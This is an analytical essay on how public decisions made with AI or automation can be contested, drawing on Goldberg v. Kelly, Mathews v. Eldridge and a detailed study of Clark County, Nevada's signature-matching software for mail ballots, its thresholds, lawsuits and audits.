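# Using AI in Public Decisions That People Must Be Able to Contest

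## What it means for a public decision to be contestable

A public decision is contestable when the person it affects can challenge it by presenting evidence to someone who can reverse it. Election offices and benefit agencies make such decisions every day, and many now use software for part of the work. Some of that software is artificial intelligence, meaning a model trained on data, but much of it is plain automation, such as a program that lists the differences between two databases. Both kinds can be right most of the time, but a person affected by a mistake still needs a way to have it corrected.

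Suppose a voter mails her ballot in a signed envelope. The election office compares her signature with a reference record, the signature it has on file for her. In Clark County, Nevada, matching software helps with this comparison. The office decides that the signatures don't match closely enough and rejects the ballot.

A footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) describes the case of Juan DeJesus, who lived in New York City in the 1960s on Home Relief, a state programme for people in need. His payments stopped because he refused counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, but he maintained that he did not use drugs. According to the footnote, he got his payments back the day after he filed suit, and nothing in the record showed that anyone had determined whether he used drugs.

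To accept losing, the voter would need to hear of the rejection while there is still time to act on it, know what the office found wrong, and have a chance to show someone with authority that the signature is hers. DeJesus would need the same notice, explanation, and chance to respond, as well as something to live on while the dispute continues. He would also want to know who said he used drugs, since he can hardly rebut a report he has never seen.

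### Accounts of legitimacy

Legitimacy is what gives even the people who lose by a decision a reason to accept it. Whether they do accept it is a separate matter, since people sometimes resist a decision they ought to accept, or put up with one despite having every reason to fight it.

Philip Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, ties legitimacy to the power to challenge decisions. He compares citizens to a newspaper's authors and editors. They act together as authors when they shape what government does through elections. They act separately as editors when they use courts, complaints and protest, where each can challenge a decision with some prospect of success. An editor influences even the articles she doesn't send back, because writers take care knowing she might object. She also shares responsibility for what she lets through, because she could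 have stopped it. Similarly, an appeal process can benefit people who never use it, provided that officials expect some people to appeal. Pettit was writing about laws and policies that serve a faction, but the mechanism applies fairly well to smaller decisions, such as the rejection of a single ballot.

*The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit, 2019) offers a test for unwelcome decisions. Someone who is harmed by a zoning decision can regard the harm as bad luck, like bad weather, if citizens share equally in controlling the state. Otherwise she has good reason to resent it, because someone else's will has prevailed over hers. Pettit allows for breaches of this standard if they are isolated and, ideally, open to remedy. This exception is harder to apply to software that repeats one mistake across thousands of files.

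The rival account holds that results matter most. Pettit, who opposes it, links it to two philosophers: Joseph Raz, for the idea that a state may serve people's aims better than they could themselves, and David Estlund, for the idea that what counts is how reliably the state judges. Pettit admits that the link is loose, so it would be unfair to attribute the simple claim that results matter most to either of them. He argues against that claim with the example of a benevolent despot. Subjects of a kind and competent dictator have good laws only for as long as the dictator wishes. The republican tradition that Pettit follows therefore regards them as slaves, even though their master is gentle.

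He also considers rule by a robot that has no will of its own and does everything citizens might want. He rejects it partly because he thinks no robot could keep the law up to date as culture and technology change. That is a guess about engineering, and it is now a weak basis for an argument. His other reason, which does not depend on what machines can do, is that people would still need some way to question the arrangement and decide whether to keep it. Without one, later generations would live under the will of whoever installed the robot.

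Still, the results view is stronger than the example of the despot suggests. Imagine two agencies that each decide 100,000 claims. One makes 100 mistakes and hears no appeals. The other makes 2,000 mistakes and corrects every one that is appealed, but only half of the people it wronged appeal. The agency without appeals leaves 100 people wronged, and the agency with appeals leaves 1,000. A claimant who had to choose between them before knowing whether her own claim would be decided wrongly would choose the agency without appeals, and her choice seems reasonable. The people who don't appeal are probably not a random half, either. In *Goldberg* the Court quoted an article on the American welfare system, according to which few dependent people have the security and tenacity needed to appeal.

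The example leaves out how anyone learned that the accurate agency makes only 100 mistakes. An agency that hears no challenges lacks one of the main ways to find its mistakes. The results view has a partial answer, because the agency could commission an audit that checks a sample of decisions whether or not anyone complained. But an auditor who works from the file may lack the fact the claimant could supply, such as that he does not take drugs. And the 100 people the agency wronged can rely only on its good average, which reflects how it treated other people.

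The psychologist Tom Tyler studied why people accept authority in practice. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarises the research as showing that people comply because they regard authorities and procedures as proper, and not only because the outcomes suit them. They accept even adverse decisions more readily when they have had a say and when someone who seems neutral and respectful has given them an explanation they can follow. Abiri concludes that accuracy alone will not determine whether the public accepts AI in government, and that people need "a credible second look".

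These findings are about acceptance, and people can accept decisions that do not deserve it. Abiri himself cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China, where legal formalities alone made even online censorship seem more legitimate. A courteous letter may likewise soothe someone whom an agency has wronged. Tyler's work bears on whether a decision is actually legitimate only to the extent that the things people respond to, such as a neutral decision-maker, also give them good reason to accept the result. They often do, since a neutral decision-maker is more likely to notice, for example, that DeJesus was telling the truth.

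### Notice and hearing in American law

When DeJesus and the other plaintiffs first sued, no rule required New York City to give notice or a hearing before it stopped a payment. The city then adopted a procedure, which the plaintiffs also challenged. They won in the District Court, and the city's Commissioner of Social Services appealed to the Supreme Court, which decided the case as *Goldberg*. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible first talked to the recipient. If a supervisor shared the doubts, the city sent the recipient a letter with its reasons for stopping the payments. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official for a review on paper. If that official agreed with the supervisor, the payments stopped at once. Recipients could get a full hearing only after that, with back pay if they won, and counsel conceded that the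 deadlines for those hearings were not met.

The Court held that this fell short of the due process that the Fourteenth Amendment requires before a state takes away someone's property. The hearing had to come before the payments stopped. A recipient must get timely notice of what the agency proposes and why, and must be able to speak to the decision-maker in person, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker must rely only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing, state the reasons for the decision, and have had no part in making the determination under review.

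The Court found no constitutional fault in the city's notice. It rejected the procedure because recipients could not appear before the official who decided their cases. Many of them could not write well enough to make a case on paper, and presenting their side could not safely be left to the caseworker, who had usually gathered the facts against them.

The majority had to choose between two mistakes. If the city pays an ineligible person while a hearing is pending, it will probably never recover the money, as the majority admitted. If it cuts off an eligible person, it may take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". The majority thought the second mistake was plainly worse. Justice Hugo Black, in dissent, was more concerned that the government would now have to keep paying people, some of them deliberate frauds, money it had never owed them.

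Six years later came the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which gave the weighing a general form. Eldridge received federal disability benefits. A state agency concluded from medical reports that his disability had ended, and he wrote back that it had described his condition wrongly: he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back. The benefits stopped anyway. To decide whether he should have had a hearing first, the Court considered three factors:

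- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure takes it away by mistake, and how far an additional safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would cost.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so it expected the typical recipient to have other resources, and medical reports are easier to review on paper than disputes about who is telling the truth. The Court added that protecting the undeserving might eventually take money from the deserving, since welfare budgets are limited. It accepted that someone in Eldridge's position would wait more than a year after the cutoff to get a hearing and a decision. In dissent, Justice William Brennan called it speculative to assume that losing benefits would cause only limited hardship. He pointed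 to indications that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

The parties also disagreed about how often the agency got things wrong, and their figures varied with the denominator. Of the reconsideration decisions that claimants appealed, 58.6% were reversed. Reversals made up 12.2% of all denials, or 3.3% without those the agency made itself on reconsideration. The Court treated none of these figures as controlling, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at every stage, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the original decision was careless. None of the figures includes people who were wrongly cut off and never appealed.

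In *Mathews*, the Court wrote that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" shapes the rules of due process. The Court was reasoning about averages within a doctrine that protects individuals, which matters a good deal for automated systems. But it used the average only to settle when and how Eldridge could challenge the decision. He kept his right to a full hearing later, and to go to court after that.

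### Evidence that other people can check

A hearing is of little use to a person who has no evidence to present. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) describe this problem for voting machines in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*. A ballot-marking device is a computer, usually with a touchscreen, that prints a paper ballot from the voter's choices. Suppose a voter touches candidate A's name and the machine, because of a bug or a hack, prints candidate B's. Even if she notices, she cannot prove the error, because nobody else saw, or should have seen, which name she touched. The official who hears her complaint cannot tell whether the machine changed her vote, she misremembers her choice, or she is lying.

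Appel and colleagues define two properties of voting systems. A system is *contestable* if, whenever an undetected software fault changes an election's outcome, the system can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is *defensible* if, whenever the reported outcome is correct, it is possible to produce convincing public evidence that it is correct, whatever malfunctions may have occurred. A voter's or official's word alone does not count as public evidence. Hand-marked paper ballots meet both definitions if officials keep them secure, audit them and can recount them before witnesses.

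Defensibility, the less obvious demand, requires public evidence that a correct result is correct. Suppose that every voting machine worked perfectly and the declared winner really won, but the losing side alleges tampering. If officials can offer only the machines' output and their own assurances, the losers have no reason to believe the result, because an election stolen through the software might look exactly the same from outside. Anyone can also make a false allegation of tampering without risk of being disproved.

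The definitions concern whole elections, but closely similar ones apply to single cases. If the office has wrongly rejected a ballot, the voter needs material that a third party can examine: the envelope, the reference signature and, if software was used, its score. If the rejection was right, the office needs the same material to show that it was. Ballot secrecy forbids anyone to watch a voter use the touchscreen, so the voter's evidence there is necessarily private. But no similar rule stops an agency from recording why it ended a payment and showing that record to the person who lost it.

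### Weighing the two errors

A *false rejection* turns away a genuine voter or an eligible claimant, and a *false acceptance* lets through a forged ballot or an ineligible claim. Many systems produce a score and compare it with a threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the right threshold depends on how bad each error is.

Let p be the probability that a case is genuine, given everything that the decision-maker knows. Let C_A be the cost of a false acceptance and C_R the cost of a false rejection, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_A. The expected cost of rejecting is p × C_R. Accepting is the cheaper course when

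(1 − p) × C_A < p × C_R.

Adding p × C_A to both sides gives C_A < p × (C_A + C_R), and so the rule is to accept when

p > C_A / (C_A + C_R).

To illustrate the rule, suppose a county receives 100,000 envelopes, of which 100 are forged, a base rate of one in a thousand. Its checking system flags 90 of the forgeries and 5% of the 99,900 genuine envelopes, or 4,995. Of the 5,085 flagged envelopes, 4,995 are therefore genuine, so p is about 0.98 for a flagged envelope. If officials think one forged vote is nine times as bad as one lost genuine vote, then C_A is 9, C_R is 1, and they should accept whenever p exceeds 0.9. With no further evidence, they should count every flagged ballot. Rejecting them all would make sense only if they thought a forged vote was more than 55 times as bad as a lost genuine one.

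A decision does less harm if people can correct it in time. Many election offices, for example, allow a *cure*, in which the voter fixes a questioned signature so that the ballot counts. If nine in ten wrongly flagged voters do this with little trouble, the average harm from a first rejection falls to about a tenth of what it would be without a cure. Setting flagged ballots aside then makes sense for anyone who thinks a forged vote is about six times as bad as a lost one. But if the notices go to old addresses, the average harm rises again, and a threshold that looked reasonable no longer is. *Goldberg* and *Mathews* differ partly for this reason, because a later hearing repairs less of the harm to a person who cannot eat in the meantime.

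Choosing C_A and C_R is a political decision, because no measurement can establish how many forged votes do as much harm as one lost vote. A lost vote harms one person, while a forged vote slightly dilutes everybody's. Appel and colleagues likewise hold that policy or law should set the greatest tolerable chance that an election audit leaves a wrong outcome standing. An engineer who picks a threshold for a signature checker has in effect picked a ratio of C_A to C_R, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The rule also adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. It gives the same answer whether the 4,995 genuine voters are a cross-section of the county or mostly old people whose handwriting has changed.

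### Contest and recourse

DeJesus could get his money back either by showing that he did not use drugs or by accepting counselling. The first would have contested the decision, which means arguing that it was wrong on the facts at the time. The second would have been recourse, which means changing one's situation or conduct to get a different result next time. Recourse is often quicker, and it may be the only useful option for someone who really is ineligible. But it is a poor substitute for someone who is eligible. DeJesus would have had to sit through treatment for an addiction that, by his account, he did not have, and the finding against him would have stayed on file.

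A person may also contest how a rule was applied without disputing the facts. Altagracia Guzman, another plaintiff in *Goldberg*, faced losing her benefits for not helping the city sue her estranged husband. She argued that the policy did not apply to a case like hers, so advice on how to comply would not have addressed her objection.

Curing a ballot is partly a contest and partly recourse. The voter contests the finding by offering evidence that she signed the envelope. But the county can count her ballot without conceding that its first comparison was mistaken, and if nobody records the mistake, the same signature may fail again at the next election. The distinction affects what a system should tell people. "Your signature did not match; sign again here" is enough for recourse. To contest the finding, the voter needs to know what the office compared her signature with. Experiments are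 needed to find out whether such explanations help people in practice.

### The alignment question

In AI research, alignment is the effort to make systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. Abiri separates it from legitimacy because the public might still question anyone's right to set a system's objectives, even if those objectives are excellent. This separation seems too sharp for decisions about ballots and benefits. The law that sets the eligibility rules often also establishes what notice a person must get and who hears the appeal, so a system that applies the eligibility test but prevents an effective appeal has followed only part of its instructions.

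For any system that helps make such decisions, we need to know whose rule it must follow, whose weighting of errors it must apply, and whose reversal it must obey. A statute, an agency's manual and a vendor's default settings can give different rules for the same case. The legislature may never have weighed false rejections against false acceptances, in which case someone else did, perhaps a contractor told to cut spending. Someone must also have the authority, time and evidence to reverse the result. A signature checker, for example, could apply the statute exactly but use a threshold its vendor chose, with a reviewer who has no authority to overrule it.

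## Signature-matching software in Clark County, Nevada

Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, is Nevada's most populous county. When the pandemic brought a surge of mail voting in 2020, the county bought an Agilis, a machine that sorts ballot envelopes, from Runbeck Election Services of Phoenix, Arizona. Runbeck sells the sorter with signature-matching software from Parascript, a Colorado company whose programs also check the signatures on most American bank cheques. Parascript trained the software on examples of genuine and forged signatures, which makes it a form of AI. In the November 2020 election, the software accepted about three signatures in ten without human review. Every signature it failed to match went to a person, so it could not reject a ballot.

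A detailed account of the system comes from *Law v. Whitmer* (2020), a suit in which Donald Trump's candidates for presidential elector contested Nevada's result. Judge James Russell dismissed it, and the Nevada Supreme Court affirmed his order four days later. His findings about the machine rest mainly on the sworn testimony of Joseph Gloria, the county's Registrar of Voters, and Jeff Ellington, Runbeck's president. Russell found both men credible, but both had reasons to want the machine to look good, so their testimony is better evidence of how it works than of its performance.

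### From the envelope to a score

The sorter photographs each envelope, looks for a signature, weighs the envelope to check whether it holds a single ballot, and reads a barcode to confirm that the ballot belongs to the current election. The software then compares the signature on the envelope with the reference record in the voter's registration file and gives the pair a score from 1 to 100. In Clark County, the sorter sent envelopes that scored 40 or higher to be counted and set the rest aside for human review.

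Parascript's *How Automated Signature Verification Supports Efficient, Reliable Vote-by-Mail Programs* (2020), a marketing paper, describes four ways in which the software compares two signatures:

- It breaks each signature into a sequence of basic pen movements, drawn from a set of 64, and looks for a way to map one sequence onto the other.
- It finds distinctive points that both signatures share, joins them in threes, and compares the resulting triangles.
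- It compares short fragments of the two signatures.
- A neural network compares more than 30 features of the whole image, such as its slant and proportions.

The software combines the results into one "confidence value". The paper does not explain how the software weighs one method against another, so a voter who learned that her signature had scored 31 would not know what to dispute. In Clark County this mattered less than it might have, because a low score alone could not get her ballot rejected.

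Parascript claims in the same paper that the software is more reliable than even well-trained staff, but it gives no error rates. The gain in speed is easier to check. Dave and Sullivan (2020), reporting for Reuters on election offices that use the software, wrote that it checks 1,000 signatures a minute, while a worker checks two or three. Clark County received roughly 455,000 mail ballots in November 2020, judging by the percentages in Russell's findings. If the software accepted 30 percent of them, or about 136,000, it saved roughly 750 to 1,150 hours of first review.

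### What a setting of 40 means

Ellington testified that a setting of 40 is only a cutoff on the vendor's own scale. It does not mean that the software accepts any signature with a 40 percent chance of being genuine, or that it accepts 40 percent of signatures. Converting a score into a probability would require knowing how often genuine signatures reach that score, how often forgeries do, and what share of all signatures are forged.

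The likelihood that an accepted or rejected signature is genuine depends heavily on how common forgeries are. As an invented example, suppose that a county receives 100,000 envelopes, of which 100 have forged signatures, and that 30 percent of genuine signatures but only 2 percent of forgeries score 40 or better, the threshold for acceptance. The software accepts 29,970 genuine signatures and 2 forgeries, so more than 99.99 percent of accepted signatures are genuine. It rejects 69,930 genuine signatures and 98 forgeries, so 99.86 percent of rejected signatures are also genuine. If half of the 100,000 signatures were forged, the same software at the same setting would accept 15,000 genuine signatures and 1,000 forgeries, and only about 94 percent of accepted signatures would be genuine.

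The signature-matching machine arrives preset at 50. Clark County set it to 40, which the plaintiffs in *Law v. Whitmer* argued was impermissibly low. Ellington replied that 50 was not a recommendation. Runbeck tells each customer to run its own tests and choose a setting it is comfortable with, and many choose one below 50. Clark County chose 40 after testing the machine before the June primary, and tested it again before November. Russell's findings record that these tests took place but give no results. Without the rates of false acceptance and false rejection at any setting, a reader cannot tell how much error the county considered acceptable.

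Ellington also testified that any setting between 15 and 85 would produce substantially similar results, because the scoring is "logarithmic". That word alone explains little, but if he was right, few signatures score in the middle of the scale, and moving the threshold from 50 to 40 hardly changes how many the machine accepts. It could still change how many forgeries the machine accepts. A tenth of a percent of the county's mail ballots is about 455 envelopes, which would barely affect the workload but would be a great many forgeries. To rule this out, someone would have to run known forgeries through the software and publish their scores.

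The trade-off in setting the threshold here also differs from the one in the cost rule for accepting or rejecting a case, because the machine cannot reject. Lowering the threshold saves staff time at some risk of false acceptance. Raising it sends more genuine voters to human reviewers, who reject some of them.

### Why most signatures went to people

In November 2020, the machine passed about 70 percent of signatures to people for review, largely because the reference records were poor. Many of these records were images from the Department of Motor Vehicles with a resolution below 200 dots per inch. According to Ellington, the software cannot recognise a signature in such an image. It detects a series of squares and sends the envelope for human review, so a poor image can prevent a match but cannot cause a false one.

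Other counties also had trouble with poor signature images. Dave and Sullivan reported that the software's approval rate fell in Larimer County, Colorado, as more of its reference signatures came from fuzzy motor-vehicle records. In Adams County, also in Colorado, the rate jumped after officials printed a box around the signature space on the envelope, which gave the software more readable images.

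Sending unreadable images to human reviewers is a sensible precaution against false acceptance, but it distributes the risk of false rejection unevenly. If a voter has a clear reference signature, the machine may accept her envelope, and then no reviewer can reject it for a mismatch, whereas a voter with only a blurred one always needs a reviewer's approval. She has done nothing to deserve the extra risk and probably does not know about it. Russell's findings do not show who these voters were or whether reviewers rejected them more often.

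In the human review, an election worker first compared the signature on the envelope with one reference signature on a screen. If the worker was unsure, the signature was checked against every one the county had for that voter, and if doubt remained, the envelope went to Gloria. State law allowed a rejection only if at least two employees agreed that the signature differed in "multiple, significant and obvious respects" from those on file. A voter whose signature was rejected could then cure the ballot.

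### Rejections and cures in November 2020

The table shows the number of county mail ballots at each of these stages. The first two numbers are estimates from the rounded shares in *Law v. Whitmer*, and the others are counts that Michael Herron, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, presented as an expert for the Democratic electors.

| Outcome | Ballots | Share of mail ballots |
|---|---|---|
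| Machine accepted the signature | about 136,000 | about 30% |
| Machine passed the signature to people | about 318,000 | about 70% |
| People initially rejected it for a mismatch | 6,864 | 1.51% |
| Voter cured the ballot | 5,506 | 1.21% |
| Rejection stood | 1,358 | 0.30% |

Reviewers accepted about 98 percent of the signatures that the machine had failed to match. A failed match was therefore very weak evidence that anything was wrong, and treating it as a rejection would have turned away hundreds of thousands of people.

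In all, 5,506 voters cured their ballots by confirming that they had signed the envelopes, so at least 80 percent of the initial rejections were false, provided that these people were the voters they claimed to be. Some of the other 1,358 ballots may have been forged, but some probably came from genuine voters who missed the notice, ran out of time or gave up, and the totals don't show how many belong to each group. People made all of these errors, and under the state's rule at least two employees had agreed on each one. They may have applied the rule faithfully, since a genuine signature can differ obviously from an old one on file.

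In Washoe County, which did not use the machine, the initial rejection rate was 1.53 percent, almost the same as in Clark County. Herron took the similarity as a sign that nothing irregular had happened. It is reasonable evidence that the machine did not greatly increase rejections, although two counties can differ in many other ways. It is almost worthless as evidence about false acceptances. If the machine had accepted 100 forgeries that human reviewers would have caught, Clark County's rate without the machine would also have been 1.53 percent.

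A better reason to expect few false acceptances is that few people seem to forge ballots. Herron built a database of known voter fraud in Nevada from 2012 to 2020 and put illegal votes at no more than 0.00054 percent of some 5.1 million ballots, or about 28. At that rate, Clark County would have received two or three illegal votes in November 2020. But the database could include only fraud that somebody noticed, so it may be missing forgeries that passed the signature check.

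### Three lawsuits

The first challenge, *Kraus v. Cegavske*, began before election day. A Nevada voter, the Trump campaign and the state Republican Party asked a court to stop the county from using the software. They argued mainly that a person had to look at each signature, because a law Nevada had passed that summer required "the clerk or an employee" of the clerk's office to check the signature on each mail ballot. Judge James Wilson disagreed, because the same law allowed counties to process ballots electronically. After a ten-hour hearing, he also found no evidence that the county's setting had let in a fraudulent ballot or kept out a valid one.

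The challengers appealed, and on election day the Nevada Supreme Court refused to halt the software during the appeal. Zunino (2020), a lawyer for the state, later filed the court's order with a federal court in *Declaration of Gregory L. Zunino*. In the order, the justices noted that many of the challengers' factual claims lacked a supporting affidavit or other record. Within two days of the order, the challengers had agreed to settle with the county and the Secretary of State. The settlement gave observers a better view of the tables where workers duplicated ballots, but it changed nothing about the Agilis. The challengers then dropped the appeal.

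Jill Stokke brought the next case, together with a member of the media and two congressional campaigns. When she tried to vote in person, election workers told her that the county already had a mail ballot in her name. The plaintiffs alleged in their *Complaint* (2020) that she had never cast it and that the software had accepted a signature that was not hers. The claim about the software was made only "on information and belief", and it was not an especially good guess, because people had approved roughly seven in ten of the signatures that the county accepted. The plaintiffs also argued that the county was misusing the software by giving it low-resolution images. But if Ellington was right, such images made the software less likely to have accepted the ballot.

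Still, Stokke's complaint was about an actual ballot. In an interview with a state investigator, which Zunino attached to his declaration, she said that she went to the election office and Gloria told her the signature on the ballot matched the one on file. She suspected that someone who was being evicted from her home had taken the ballot. Gloria gave her a way to challenge the decision by offering her a provisional ballot if she would give a written statement about the possible theft. She declined because she did not want to implicate someone in a crime without proof.

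Federal judge Andrew Gordon refused an injunction the day after the plaintiffs filed (Reagan 2023, *Challenges to the 2020 Vote Count in Nevada*, a Federal Judicial Center case study). He saw "little to no evidence" that the machine was working improperly or verifying the wrong signatures. The plaintiffs withdrew the suit later that month.

In *Law v. Whitmer*, the last of the cases, the Republican electors sought the most. They wanted the court to declare Trump the winner in Nevada or annul the presidential election there. Joe Biden had won the state by 33,596 votes. State law allowed election contests on several grounds, including malfeasance by the election board and payments meant to alter the outcome. Two other grounds bore directly on the software's accuracy. The electors could try to prove a malfunction serious enough to raise reasonable doubt about the outcome, or enough illegal or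 uncounted votes to equal the margin or otherwise raise such doubt. To reach the margin through the software alone, about a quarter of the signatures it accepted would have had to be invalid. A false acceptance rate of one in a thousand would have mattered to the roughly 136 voters concerned, but would have been far too low to decide the case.

Nevada had no settled rule on how strong the proof must be in such a contest. Russell borrowed the standard of "clear and convincing evidence" from other states, because a successful contest takes away the votes of people who did nothing wrong. He added that the electors would have lost under any standard.

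Russell also defined a malfunction as a failure to work in the normal or correct manner. On that definition, a machine with a badly chosen threshold may not have malfunctioned if it ran exactly as its maker intended. Choosing that threshold would not be malfeasance either, in his view, unless officials knew they were doing wrong. Someone who objects to a threshold that officials chose in good faith would then have to prove its effects, vote by vote or with a sound statistical estimate.

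### The evidence a challenger could obtain

The electors in *Law v. Whitmer* had a real chance to gather evidence. Russell let each side take 15 depositions on 48 hours' notice, and the parties could question the registrar and the president of the company that made the machine. But the electors used their time poorly. They sued on November 17 and didn't send their first deposition notices until November 27, two days after the November 25 deadline to disclose their evidence.

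The electors produced little evidence about the software. One election worker testified that the county had counted ballots with strange signatures, but she had not seen the reference signatures. Another witness described one signature that did not seem to match, but had no evidence that someone other than the voter had written it. Two of the electors' experts relied on a telephone survey and commercial voter databases whose origins they could not properly explain. A third expert based nearly all his opinions on a handful of affidavits he had not checked.

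A random sample of the envelopes the machine had accepted would have been far more useful. Qualified examiners could have compared each one with the voter's full signature history, without knowing its score, and then contacted the voters in doubtful cases. Russell's findings do not mention either side producing such a sample, or the county refusing a request for one. The county did not need one to win, because the electors had the burden of proof, but its victory established only that they had failed to show widespread error. In the terms of Appel and colleagues, the election might still have been correct, but it was not defensible with respect to the machine's acceptances. People who doubted those acceptances had been given testimony rather than results they could check.

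Individual voters face the same problem. Garrett Smith said in a written declaration that he had not voted, but that the county's website listed a ballot in his name as accepted. Russell discounted this as hearsay and noted that the ballot might belong to someone else with the same name. The envelope, the reference signature and the sorting record could probably have settled the matter, but Smith did not have them to attach.

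A successful challenge to an acceptance may come too late, because once workers separate a ballot from its envelope, nobody can tell which ballot to remove from the count. Voters can still cure a wrongly rejected ballot before the deadline. If someone else has voted in a voter's name, the voter can perhaps cast a provisional ballot, as Gloria offered Stokke, but the forged vote stays in the total. False acceptances therefore need a check during the count that does not depend on a complaint.

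### Nevada's daily audit

Nevada introduced a check of this kind in 2021. *NRS 293.269937* (2022), part of the Nevada Revised Statutes, requires a county that verifies mail-ballot signatures with an electronic device to test the device's accuracy before each election. While processing ballots, the county must also audit the device daily by having people review at least 1 percent of the signatures verified that day. The reviewers must not all belong to the same party, and the county clerk must write a report on each day's audit.

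This is a considerable improvement on 2020, when nobody had to review the signatures the machine accepted. But the statute does not require the sample to be random. It sets no error rate at which a county must change the threshold or stop using the device, and it does not itself require the clerk to publish the reports.

The accuracy test is also odd in requiring that the device apply the same standards as a person would. In 2020 the machine matched about 30 percent of signatures, and people then accepted about 98 percent of the rest, so their standards plainly differed. The requirement makes more sense if it means only that a person would also accept the signatures that the machine accepts. Even then, it treats human judgment as correct, though human reviewers in Clark County had made more than 5,000 false rejections in a single election.

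How much can a 1 percent audit reveal? Suppose that the sample is random and that the reviewers recognise every false acceptance they see. Each false acceptance then has a 99 percent chance of escaping the sample. If there are K of them, the chance that all of them escape is approximately

0.99^K.

The chance that an audit finds no errors falls to 5 percent when K, the number of false acceptances, is about 298. So if an audit of the whole election finds no errors, we can be 95 percent confident that the machine made no more than about 300 false acceptances.

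The limit of 300 errors does not depend on the number of ballots, because a smaller county draws a smaller sample. If the machine accepts 136,000 signatures, reviewers examine 1,360 of them, and 300 errors would be an error rate of about 0.2 percent. If it accepts 20,000, reviewers examine only 200, and 300 errors would be a rate of 1.5 percent. A clean audit cannot rule out 300 errors, though there may have been none.

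A clean audit of 1 percent of the accepted signatures would limit undetected false acceptances to about 300, and finding a single error in that sample would raise the limit to about 470. That is reassuring in a presidential contest with a margin of 33,596 votes, but less so in a local race. *Improving Signature Verification and Curing Processes in California*, from the UCLA Voting Rights Project, reports that a city council seat in Anaheim, California, was decided by 78 votes in 2022. To limit undetected false acceptances to 78, a clean audit would have to cover just under 4 percent of the accepted signatures.

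The calculation also assumes that reviewers spot every forgery they see, but a skilled forgery that passes the software's check might well fool them too. If they spot only half, the limit after a clean audit doubles to about 600.

An audit of accepted signatures cannot measure false rejections, because the machine passes all the doubtful cases to people. To measure false rejections, a county would have to sample the rejected envelopes and try to reach the voters who did not cure them. The 1,358 rejections that stood in 2020 would have been a manageable number to start with.

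### Audits in other counties

Dave and Sullivan found at least 29 counties in eight states that planned to use Parascript's software in the November 2020 election. A Parascript vice president put the number at about 70 large counties, according to the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project's *Behind the Scenes of Mail Voting* (2021). Many counties counted a ballot without further review if the software matched its signature. If the software found no match, a person typically reviewed the signature, as in Clark County.

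Each county could choose its own threshold, and approval rates varied widely even within one state. In Colorado the software approved about 20 percent of signatures in Denver County, 40 percent in Douglas County and 50 percent in Larimer County. Denver's elections director told Reuters that other counties were using the software too permissively and risked counting illegitimate votes. Larimer's clerk said her office loved it. Parascript attributed the differences to turnout, envelope design, scanners and the quality of the signatures on file. All of these probably matter, but approval rates alone cannot show whether Larimer accepted more forgeries or had clearer images.

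The amount of auditing also varied. Colorado required staff to review at least 2 percent of the software's approvals. By the same calculation as before, if a random sample of that size contained no errors, there could still be up to about 150 false acceptances. Pierce County, Washington, reviewed at least 3 percent, which lowers that limit to about 100, and also checked the approvals with the lowest scores. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate, but checking the weakest matches as well seems especially worthwhile because it is more likely to find errors. Two California counties reviewed every approval, which removes the sampling problem but also most of the labour savings.

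Officials who spoke to Reuters could recall only one mistake, in Oregon, where the software had accepted the word "deceased" as the signature of a voter named Denise. An official in Douglas County said that the software had never failed an audit in the five elections he had worked there. That record is encouraging, but small audits could miss many errors, and none of the officials had analysed whether the software treated racial or other groups differently.

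### Does the software lead people to reject more ballots?

In *Signature Verification and Mail Ballots* (2020), Arjon, Bloomgarden and colleagues examined signature checking in California, using voting data from all 58 counties for 2004 to 2018 and interviews with officials in 33 of them. According to VentureBeat's *Automatic signature verification software threatens to disenfranchise U.S. voters*, they found that software raised the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, or 74 percent, in counties that "lacked human review". That works out to a rise from about 2.3 percent to about 4 percent.

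The description is puzzling, because the Stanford-MIT project reported that only nine of the 33 surveyed counties used such software and that none of them let it reject a signature by itself. If so, a person also reviewed the signatures behind the extra rejections. Automation bias may explain them, since a reviewer who knows that the software failed to match a signature may look at it more suspiciously. Election experts raised a similar worry with Reuters. If this happens, human review offers less protection than it appears to.

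But the comparison cannot establish this, because counties chose whether to buy the software, and those that did may have been larger, busier or harder on signatures to begin with. Clark and Washoe counties had nearly identical initial rejection rates, which gives no sign of an increase, but they are only two counties in one election. The California data are also old. According to the UCLA project, the state now requires officials to start by presuming that a signature is the voter's, and a California bill published by LegiScan requires an official to look at any signature that the software fails to match. A fairer test would give reviewers the same signatures with and without the software's result.

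### Independent tests of the software

Independent tests could at least show how often the software itself makes mistakes. VentureBeat reported in 2020 that benchmarks of deployed products were hard to find and that vendors did not have to publish their error rates. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that advises election offices, recommended that counties accept only nearly perfect matches and have people check a sample, but it did not specify an acceptable error rate or a sample size.

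The academic results that VentureBeat cited don't show how accurate Clark County's software is, because they come from other algorithms and other collections of signatures. In one study, accuracy ranged from 94.37 to 99.96 percent. In a review, identification rates ranged from 74.3 percent on samples from 1,000 writers to 96.7 percent on a set from 657. These results mostly show that a program's accuracy depends heavily on the signatures used to test it, which is a good reason to test it on voters' actual records, including blurred motor-vehicle images.

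The UCLA project has since asked California to commission a test of the vendors' accuracy and bias from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops measurement standards. It also wants counties to report rejections and cures by race and ethnicity. By its count, more than 100,000 California voters lost their votes in the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections over signature discrepancies they never cured. That total includes counties with and without the software, so it can't be attributed to the software.

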